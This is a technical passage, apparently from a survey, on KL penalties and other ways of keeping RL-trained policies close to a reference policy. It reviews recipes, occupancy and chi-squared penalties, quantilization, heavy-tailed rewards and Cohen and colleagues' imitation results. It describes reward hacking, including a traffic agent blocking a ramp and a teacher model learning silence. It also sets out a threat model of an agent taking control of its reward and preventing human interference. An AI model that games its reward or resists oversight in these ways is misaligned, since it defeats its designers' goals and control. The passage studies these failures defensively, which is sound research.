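Language models have a milder form of the problem, because they choose among discrete tokens. If the policy always writes a token that the reference would choose once in a billion times, the KL divergence at that position is about 21 nats, and it would be only 7 nats higher if the reference chose the token a thousand times less often. But a long response can contain many such tokens, and their divergences add up.

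The estimator x − 1 − ln x can also cause instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that it can give unlimited weight to tokens that are much less likely under the current model than under the reference. The paper corrects this by multiplying each token's estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability when the response was generated.

### Which recipes still use the penalty

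The penalty remains standard in RLHF. Developers usually keep β small and fixed, although the first RLHF system for language models adjusted it during training. Practice varies more with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks an answer or runs tests.

Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools have dropped the penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to complete tasks through a command line. Lambert, who worked on the project, says a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to 0.

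Lambert gives two reasons for the change. First, verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Second, the harmful drift in long tasks is between the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy being trained, which can differ because the generating copy lags behind or runs on different software. Ivison and colleagues handle this by ignoring tokens to which the two copies assign very different probabilities. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty.

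However, a verifiable reward is still a proxy. Ivison and colleagues had another language model inspect their automatically generated tasks. It judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% leaked the answer, so they used a model to repair the faulty tasks. Without these repairs, a developer would be training on a badly flawed reward with no penalty to restrain the model.

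Recipes that keep the penalty mostly do so for stability and to preserve exploration:

- *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it so that the model continues to try varied responses, and to limit overfitting to spurious rewards. It argues that the case for removing the penalty often applies only to models that have not yet had supervised fine-tuning.
- *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning and uses the penalty to stop the model from learning to give up early.
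- *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for writing database queries, sets β to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 after that. Without the early penalty, the model's choices quickly became less varied and its accuracy stopped improving.
- *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, finds that with the penalty, scores on recorded steps are a better guide to success on live tasks.
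- *Euston* (2026), a recipe for making a model less sycophantic about mathematics, uses a β of only 0.001 to leave the model free to change, and tests separately for damage to its general abilities.

With a reward of 0 or 1 and a KL penalty weight β of 0.001, the optimal policy's odds of giving a correct answer are e¹⁰⁰⁰ times the reference policy's, so the penalty hardly discourages any response that scores well. It can still slow the model's movement during training and favour correct responses that were already likely under the reference policy.

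*Scaling Up RL* and the recipe for shorter reasoning also periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the trained model. *Scaling Up RL* does this because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training and progress slows. But the resets remove any fixed limit on how far the model can move from the original reference. If every round reached its optimum, eight rounds at β = 4 would end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In the three-response example, that policy gives the harmful response 93% of the time.

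The penalty can also help when the copy of the model that generates responses lags behind the copy being trained. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty with β = 0.005 stabilised training that this lag had made unstable, but only in the two stable versions in their comparison of estimators. Token masking, as in *Tmax*, also addresses this problem, so a recipe with β = 0 may still restrict how quickly the policy changes.

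Some developers choose the penalty's weight task by task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *APO* (2025) reports that, for models that handle both images and text, removing the penalty speeds up gains in reasoning but causes the model to lose more of its general abilities.

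## Other measures of distance from a reference policy

A KL penalty in RLHF compares how likely two language models are to give the same response. For an agent that acts over many steps, designers can also compare the situations the two policies lead to, which can differ greatly even when the actions are nearly the same. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with an agent that gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. The reference policy imitates a conventional insulin controller. A policy trained on the proxy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at each decision, so a penalty on the difference in actions stays small. But the shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

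### Comparing actions and comparing situations

A simpler case has the same structure. Suppose an agent starts in a good room with a one-way door to a bad room. At each step, the reference policy goes through the door with probability 1%, and a new policy does so with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their actions in the good room is only 0.004 nats. But after 100 steps, the reference policy is still in the good room 37% of the time, and the new policy 13% of the time. If the proxy mistakenly rewards being in the bad room, the new policy gains a lot of proxy reward for almost no penalty.

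Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment like this, with extra states where the two rewards agree, to prove a general result. For almost any penalty on action probabilities, and any weight fixed in advance, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

They instead penalise the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures. In the insulin example, the occupancy measure includes the share of time the patient spends at each glucose level, so the penalty grows as soon as those levels move away from those under the reference policy. They test one version that compares state-action pairs and another that compares only states.

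For a chatbot that gives a single response, the distinction disappears. Both policies receive prompts from the same distribution, so their occupancy measures can differ only through their responses. For KL divergence, the distinction also disappears if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. It can return when a model talks with a user or works with tools, since the replies can be random and different actions can lead to the same state. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues expected developers to start training models on such interactions, and developers now do so with recipes such as *Tmax*.

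### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. If μ is the trained policy's occupancy measure and μ_ref is the reference's, then

χ²(μ, μ_ref) = the sum over all state-action pairs of (μ − μ_ref)²/μ_ref

The χ² divergence equals the average of μ/μ_ref over the trained policy's visits, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the trained policy visits a state-action pair 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, each visit counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 1,000 in the χ² average. If it visits the pair a million times as often, the values are 13.8 and 1,000,000.

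In the earlier example with three responses, the reference policy gave the exploit a probability of 0.1%, and the optimal policy at β = 1 raised this to 11%. The KL divergence was 0.49 nats. The χ² divergence is 12.6, 12.5 of which comes from the exploit.

### A lower limit on true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the situations they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with r, the correlation between the two rewards over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. They assume only that r is positive, so the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about things the reference never does. Their Theorem 5.1 is

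true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The true gain is the trained policy's average true reward per step minus the reference's, with later steps discounted. The proxy gain is the same difference in proxy reward. σ_true and σ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the reference's visits, so the formula measures both gains in standard deviations. The χ² term is the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures. The theorem covers only policies that stay within the state-action pairs the reference visits.

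The proof shifts and rescales both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the proxy's error, which under the reference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure from μ_ref to μ can raise that mean by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². The proxy gain is therefore at most r times the true gain plus this amount, and rearranging gives the theorem.

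Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy gains 1.5 standard deviations of proxy reward. If χ² is 4, the bracketed term is 1.5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.3, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the bracketed term is −0.3, so the true reward might fall.

Since r and the standard deviations don't depend on the trained policy, the designer can push up this lower limit by maximising

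proxy return − λ × √χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

The weight is 0.6σ at r = 0.8 and 0.8σ at r = 0.6, so the penalty is heavier when the proxy is less reliable. The choice of reward units doesn't affect the best policy, because multiplying every proxy reward by ten also multiplies σ and λ by ten.

In the three-response example, r is about 0.56 and σ is about 0.34, which makes λ 0.28. The optimal policy gives the good second response 94% of the time and the exploit 6% of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.65, compared with 0.107 under a KL penalty with the best possible weight. The second response is 99 times as common as the exploit under the reference policy, so raising its probability adds much less to the χ² penalty.

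However, r is normally unknown, because computing it requires the true reward. A designer who guessed 0.9 in this example would set λ to 0.15. The exploit's probability would rise to 17% and the expected true reward would drop to about −0.01, below the reference's 0.094. The designer may be able to estimate r by having people carefully rate a sample of the reference's behaviour. But a small sample could easily miss a response that occurs once in a thousand times, and without it the two rewards would agree perfectly.

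Even with the right r, the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy has a lower limit above zero. In such an environment, the penalty can prevent a loss of true reward but doesn't guarantee a gain.

### Tests in five environments

To apply this penalty, the designer must estimate how often each policy visits each state-action pair. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the state-action pairs visited by one policy from those visited by the other, and its output estimates the logarithm of μ/μ_ref. At each step, the algorithm subtracts λ/√χ² times the estimated ratio from the proxy reward. It alternates between updating this network and the policy.

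Besides insulin dosing, they tested four tasks:

- In traffic control, the proxy is the cars' average speed and the true reward depends on commute times. An agent can exploit the proxy by parking a car on a motorway's entry ramp, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions about lockdowns.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler where all of them look watered.
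- In RLHF, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

Each policy was trained with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at each method's best weight, with rewards for traffic and glucose in thousands.

| | No penalty | Reference | Action KL | State-action KL | State-action χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
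| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | same as action KL | 16.94 |

For glucose, most of the benefit came from comparing states as well as actions. Switching from action KL to state-action KL raised the true reward by 24.5, and switching from there to χ² added only 1.3. None of the 14 weights tried for action KL beat the reference policy. In the gridworld, most of the gain came from switching to χ². In RLHF, KL and χ² had similar scores, but χ² was more consistent. Another language model rated the χ² model's responses above the starting model's 52% to 54% of the time, depending on the seed. With KL, the range was 12% to 54% because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking.

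One exception came from the traffic task, where χ² on states alone did worse than χ² on actions. Its median was −2.18, barely better than the reference, compared with −1.29 for actions. Theorem 5.1 applies to comparisons of states alone only when the rewards don't depend on the action, which may not be true here because the traffic rewards include a term for acceleration. In the pandemic task, however, comparing states alone worked better than comparing state-action pairs.

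Laidlaw and colleagues picked each method's best weight using the true reward, which a designer would not have. The table therefore shows how the penalties compare when each is ideally tuned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses several of these environments and also uses the true reward to choose the type of divergence and the weight for its penalised baselines.

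The weight strongly affected the glucose results. With state-action χ², the true reward was between −55.2 and −47.5 for weights from 0.1σ to 0.5σ, but −164.0 at 0.01σ and −113.3 at 1.0σ. The best weight was 0.2σ, which the formula gives only if r is about 0.98. The result at 1.0σ is odd. No policy's proxy gain can exceed σ√χ², so at that weight no policy can score higher than the reference after the penalty, and exact training would have gained nothing by moving away from it. Errors in the estimated ratios probably contributed to the poor result.

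### Preparing for the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* improves on the theorem by asking which true reward, among all those with correlation r to the proxy, would be worst for a given policy. If G is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst possible true gain, also in standard deviations, is

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

The difference from Theorem 5.1 is the G² under the root. Part of the policy's movement away from the reference produces the proxy gain, and the correlation already determines how much true reward that part brings. Only the remaining movement can expose the policy to unknown errors. In the three-response example, this objective lowers the exploit's probability from 6% to 5% and raises the expected true reward from 0.65 to 0.71.

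In tests on the same five environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their true returns were competitive. The better worst-case returns are less impressive because the new method maximises worst-case return directly. The evaluation also excludes runs that visit state-action pairs the reference policy never visits, and separately reports how often these visits occur.

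Such visits are a weakness of the original method. In theory the penalty for them is infinite, but Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm updates the network that estimates the ratios only a few times per round. The follow-up found that the resulting policies still visited some of these pairs, and that training the network for longer greatly reduced the visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also cap the penalty at each step, because training crashed without one.

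According to the follow-up, there is no principled method for choosing r. Its approach is to train policies with several values of r and keep the value whose policy has the best worst-case return, which gives 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the other two. This avoids using the true reward. But each value of r defines its own set of possible true rewards, so the worst-case returns being compared are taken over different sets.

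Sometimes no weight λ gives a good policy the highest penalized return. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy return of 10, a good policy has 14 at a distance of 4, and a hacking policy has 20 at a distance of 6. The good policy beats the reference only if λ is below 1, and it beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 3. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report this problem for occupancy penalties in four gridworlds. In many cases, no weight ranked the truly good policy above both the hacking policy and one that had stopped learning before it could hack.

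### Sampling from the best of the reference's behaviour

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, which directly limits how much more likely any action can become than under the reference policy. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash.

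A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and keeps the best fraction q, measured by the reference's probabilities. It then samples from these actions in the same proportions as the reference. At q = 1%, each action either becomes 100 times as likely or gets zero probability (apart from one at the cut-off, which can fall in between). No harm can therefore become more than 100 times as likely, including harms nobody has thought of. If the reference causes a crash once in a million decisions, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand. The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of all policies that keep within this factor of 100, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

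Best-of-n sampling has a similar upper bound. It can select a response only if that response is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's probability under the reference policy.

In the three-response example, the second response and the exploit together make up 10% of the reference's behaviour. A quantilizer with q = 10% therefore gives the second response 99% of the time and the exploit 1% of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.94. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the proxy rewards, so the result would be the same if the exploit scored 5 million instead of 5. The result does depend heavily on q. The expected true reward falls to 0.4 at q = 1% and to −5 at q = 0.1%, where the policy always gives the exploit.

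The strength of the guarantee depends on the reference policy. Ordinary actions might cause large harms but also equally large benefits that offset them, and a quantilizer could then multiply the harms a hundredfold without keeping the benefits.

Repeated decisions also weaken quantilization's limit on harm. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately at q = 10%, a harm that requires one particular combination of choices can become ten billion times as likely. Ranking complete plans and sampling from the best 10% limits the increase to a factor of 10, but there are far more plans than single actions to consider. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for choosing a whole policy in environments with finitely many states.

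### Why total variation distance fails

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. It equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy into the other. A limit of 0.01 sounds strict because it lets the trained policy differ from the reference in at most one case in a hundred.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that such a limit fails even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. The policy with the highest expected reward within the limit makes an action more likely than the reference does only if that action maximises the flawed reward. If it made some other action more likely, moving a little of the added probability to a reward-maximising action would raise the expected reward. The policy would stay within the limit, because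 taking the probability away reduces the distance from the reference and adding it elsewhere increases the distance by no more than the same amount. The original policy therefore could not have had the highest expected reward.

In the three-response example, with a limit of 0.01 on total variation, the policy moves one percentage point of probability from the first response to the exploit. The exploit's probability rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the expected true reward falls from 0.094 to 0.044. A tighter limit reduces the loss but never produces a gain. A weighted penalty on total variation is no better, because the penalty is the same whichever response gains probability, so any probability that moves goes to the exploit.

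The measures differ most in how they treat very rare actions. A quantilizer at q = 1% that reaches its limit is 0.99 from the reference in total variation, 4.6 nats in KL and 99 in χ². The table shows the highest probability a policy could give to an action that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference, if each of these distances were the limit.

| Measure | Limit | Highest probability of the action |
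|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.99 | 99% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 25% |
| χ² divergence | 99 | 0.03% |
| Increase in any action's probability | 100-fold | 0.00001% |

Cohen and colleagues consider KL divergence safer than total variation because a finite KL divergence rules out anything the reference policy would never do. But they also argue that KL divergence becomes unreliable when the reference policy only imitates a trusted policy.

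### Penalising only what the reward model has not seen

All of these measures penalise distance from the reference even where the proxy is accurate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead penalise a language model only when it goes beyond the reward model's training data. They train the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token in that data. During training, their method gives the lowest possible value to any token that would not occur in the data and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. In theory, the language model can then move any distance from its starting point, provided it stays within the data.

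A test of whether this boundary matters paired responses a model produced during RLHF with the starting model's responses to the same prompts, and used a larger reward model as the judge. The proxy agreed with the judge on 75.91% of pairs when the responses stayed within the data, and on 58.10% when they did not. The share of responses outside the data grew during training.

In practice, this approach removes only part of the choice involved in setting a weight. A language model gives every token at least a small probability, so a designer has to decide how low a token's probability must be before the token counts as absent from the data. An accuracy of about 76% also leaves many errors inside the boundary, where this method applies no penalty.

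## Why staying close to the reference policy can fail

A trained policy can be unsafe even when a distance penalty keeps it a small measured distance from a reference policy that is assumed to be safe. A small KL divergence can still allow a rare response to dominate the average reward. The reference may also be only an imitation of the policy that the designers trust. And even a small change in behaviour can be for the worse.

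### Rare responses with enormous rewards

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL limit does not cap the average proxy reward if that reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target.

Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. A new policy raises this probability to 10/t for one chosen t and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. All the responses that gain probability earn more than t, so the average reward rises by at least about 10. (Rewards above t average 2t in this case, so the actual gain is about 20.) With p = 10/t and q = 1/t², the KL divergence is

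p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| t | Probability under reference | Probability under new policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The gain in average reward is about the same in every row, but the KL divergence falls towards zero because it is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of p/q, which grows much more slowly than t. If the reward instead had a light tail, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the logarithm would grow in proportion to t and the KL divergence would stay near 10 nats. Any method of raising the average reward by 10 in that case would require a KL divergence of at least about 7.6 nats.

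A heavier KL weight doesn't solve the problem. At β = 1,000, the policy in the last row incurs a penalty of 0.15 and achieves a gain of 20, and for any larger β there is a larger t for which the gain still exceeds the penalty. In the formula for the optimal policy, the average of e^(r/β) is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by multiplying the probability of every response with reward above t by one factor and that of every other response by another. The KL divergence between the two models then equals the divergence between their reward distributions, so the table applies unchanged. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the KL divergence is this small, and almost all of the extra proxy reward is error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops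 being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little strong, since a policy this close to the reference is about as good as the reference, and the designer loses only the improvement that training was supposed to bring.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence will grow together, which might still improve the true reward. They worry more about what happens when designers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. The policy can then raise its proxy reward only by making its hacks more extreme, and it must offset the added divergence by hacking less often or by giving worse responses the rest of the time. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, giving worse responses sacrifices less of it than hacking less often.

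### Light tails and independent errors

Staying close to the reference policy works better when the proxy reward, which is the true reward plus an error, has light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. For example, if both are normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviations of 1 for the true reward and 2 for the error, then at β = 0.5 the optimal policy raises the average true reward by 2 and the average error by 8. The responses improve, although four-fifths of the apparent gain is error.

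This depends heavily on independence. It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A proxy reward of 10 then requires either a response ten standard deviations better than average or an ordinary response with an error of about five standard deviations, which is far more likely. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards therefore brings the average true reward to about 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among ordinary responses the selection favours those near the top of the range.)

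El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. But in another case, where worse responses tend to have larger errors, the goal falls to its minimum. Suppose that, in this second case, the true reward averages 1 and the error has the 1/t² tail from the table. Responses with a proxy reward above 100 then have an average true reward of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of 1/t⁴, the average is about 0.00000001, so a lighter tail is not always safer.

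The reward models tested so far mostly look light-tailed on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random tokens. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The chat model would almost never write the highest-scoring string they found, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would be only 0.03 higher. Since over-optimisation also happens with light-tailed reward models, they suspect that the reward models' errors are not independent of response quality.

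A reward model's behaviour on ordinary text may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the outputs that optimisation finds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a language model to attack a reward model with token sequences that need not make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail. The score from a second reward model, not used in training, rose and then fell.

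Their remedy is Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio before taking the logarithm. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is chi-squared divergence. For the policies in the table, χ² is about 100 in every row, so this penalty doesn't vanish as t grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward if the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This result doesn't cover heavier tails, such as those that fall like a power of t. For example, if the reference exceeded t with probability 1/t^1.5, raising that probability to 10/t would give a χ² of 1 at t = 10,000 and only 0.1 at t = 1,000,000.

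In the attack, the second model's score levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of falling. The same happened in tests that made ordinary rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. However, all the runs used β = 1, and Rényi divergence at orders above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a heavier penalty. This may explain part of the difference.

### Bounding the reward

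A simpler remedy is to bound the reward, since a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. If the designer clips rewards at 100 in the worked example, choosing t above 100 no longer helps. The same change to the policy then raises expected reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.6 nats from the reference policy.

In the language-model experiments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect to raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 0.1. The proxy reward fell, but the model's responses won more comparisons. A reward-shaping function that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly gave worse results early in training and led to reward hacking later.

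Clipping can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A flawed reward can also remain unsafe when it is bounded. In the three-response example, the exploit had a proxy reward of only 5 and still dominated the policy at low β.

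### A reference that only imitates the trusted policy

In RLHF, the reference is usually a language model that learned most of its abilities by predicting human text. The designers may trust the people who wrote the text, but the penalty measures distance from the model. Cohen and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, July 2025) show that a policy's distance from the model can be completely different from its distance from the people. If a careful person never gives a certain dangerous instruction, and a model that imitates this person gives it once in 1,000 responses, the person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A trained policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. Training the imitator to predict the person reduces only the person's divergence from the imitator, which can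 be tiny even when the imitator sometimes does things the person never would.

The problem is worst in new situations. A careful imitator assigns probability to many explanations of what it has seen, including that the person will go on behaving as before, and that the person will do so only until some unprecedented event and then act quite differently. Both explanations fit the past equally well, so more data from before the event cannot change their relative weight. The imitator can prefer the simpler explanation, but it has to leave some probability for simple alternatives, and reinforcement learning can then amplify one of them. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, described earlier, relied on the same kind of twin model to avoid unprecedented events, but here such models are a problem for the designer.

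Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives each an initial weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits. Their Theorem 1 says that once a simple unprecedented event happens, some policy with nearly the maximum proxy reward is only a moderate KL divergence from the imitator. The proof runs as follows:

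1. Take a policy π* with nearly the maximum expected proxy reward. A program can find it by search, so describing π* takes little more than the reward function and a target for the search.
2. For every program the imitator considers, construct a twin that behaves identically until the event and follows π* afterwards. The twin is longer by at most Δ bits, which describe the reward function, the event, the search target and a few fixed instructions.
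3. Each twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. Until the event the two make the same predictions, so the data leave this ratio unchanged.
4. When the event happens, the twins therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under π*, so the KL divergence of π* from the imitator is at most Δ × ln 2.

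If Δ is 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats for the rest of the agent's life. Over ten million tokens, that averages about 0.00007 nats per token. The agent can copy the imitator without penalty until the event happens and only then switch to π*.

The bound holds even if the people being imitated would never behave like π*, and it doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only because simple events stop being new once they have happened, and there are always more to come. For example, reaching step one trillion is easy to describe and new when it happens. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Bounding the reward doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes a total reward between 0 and 1.

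This is dangerous only if near-maximal proxy reward is harmful and the agent can find a policy that achieves it. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward and prevents people from interfering. A weak agent, or one whose reward is nearly right, could have the same KL budget and do no damage.

### The silent teacher

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so in 2024 Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, then a strong open language model. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, but reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a separate classifier rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and a hard cap limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats.

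The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The classifier scored the student's silence as neutral, at 0.5, and empty turns left room for more replies. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the reference policy, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. When allowed 10 nats, it could stay silent only part of the time. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little divergence. In the proof, too, the divergence comes from a single switch to a simple behaviour.

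GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of cases and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. Doubling the conversation length under the same cap halved the average divergence per token, but silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should pay attention to total divergence instead of the average per token.

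The experiment also gives some evidence that the imitator differs from the people it imitates. A policy with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Their guess about Mixtral's training data is plausible, and if it is right, the 10-nat teacher is more than 10 nats from the human data.

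They acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the failure that the theorem describes. Silence probably earned close to the maximum reward, but that wasn't what made it simple, so the experiment did not test the claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. They also did only seven training runs, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The results support the more modest claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour to which the reference policy assigns a low probability, even under a fairly tight limit.

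### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to change the reference. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person it learns from. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the person for help with the probability left over. Here is an example with three equally weighted models:

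| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Model 3 | 65% | 35% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 65% | 31.7% | 3.3% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator (lowest) | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

An agent penalized for KL divergence from the ordinary imitator could make action C much more common. If the pessimistic imitator is the reference instead, the penalty for action C is infinite.

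The general guarantee holds if the set contains a correct model of the person. The lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action is then never higher than the person's own, so every log-ratio is at least as large against the pessimistic imitator as against the person. A KL limit against the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit against the person. To keep the correct model in the set, the designer has to make the set large enough by choosing a small α. A model stays in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If the correct model's initial weight is w, setting α below δ × w keeps it in permanently with probability at least 1 − δ. If w is one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in a hundred million. A set that large will also contain many wrong models, and their disagreements produce requests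 for help.

The requests become rarer as the imitator learns. If the probability of asking is cubed at each step, the sum over time is finite, so the probability must fall towards zero. The total number of requests could still be unlimited, because a probability that falls like 1/t^0.4 meets this condition but has an infinite sum. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent tied to human behaviour may never reach the best possible performance.

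They knew of no practical version. An ensemble could stand in for the set of plausible models, but they hesitated to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

A later method, from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), applies a similar rule to several existing models. It draws a response from one of them at random. The chance of accepting that response is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all their probabilities for it. If the method accepts nothing after a set number of rounds, it abstains. With three models and s set to 2, a response with probabilities of 8%, 10% and 12% is accepted 90% of the time, while one with 0.1%, 0.1% and 20% is accepted only about 1.5% of the time.

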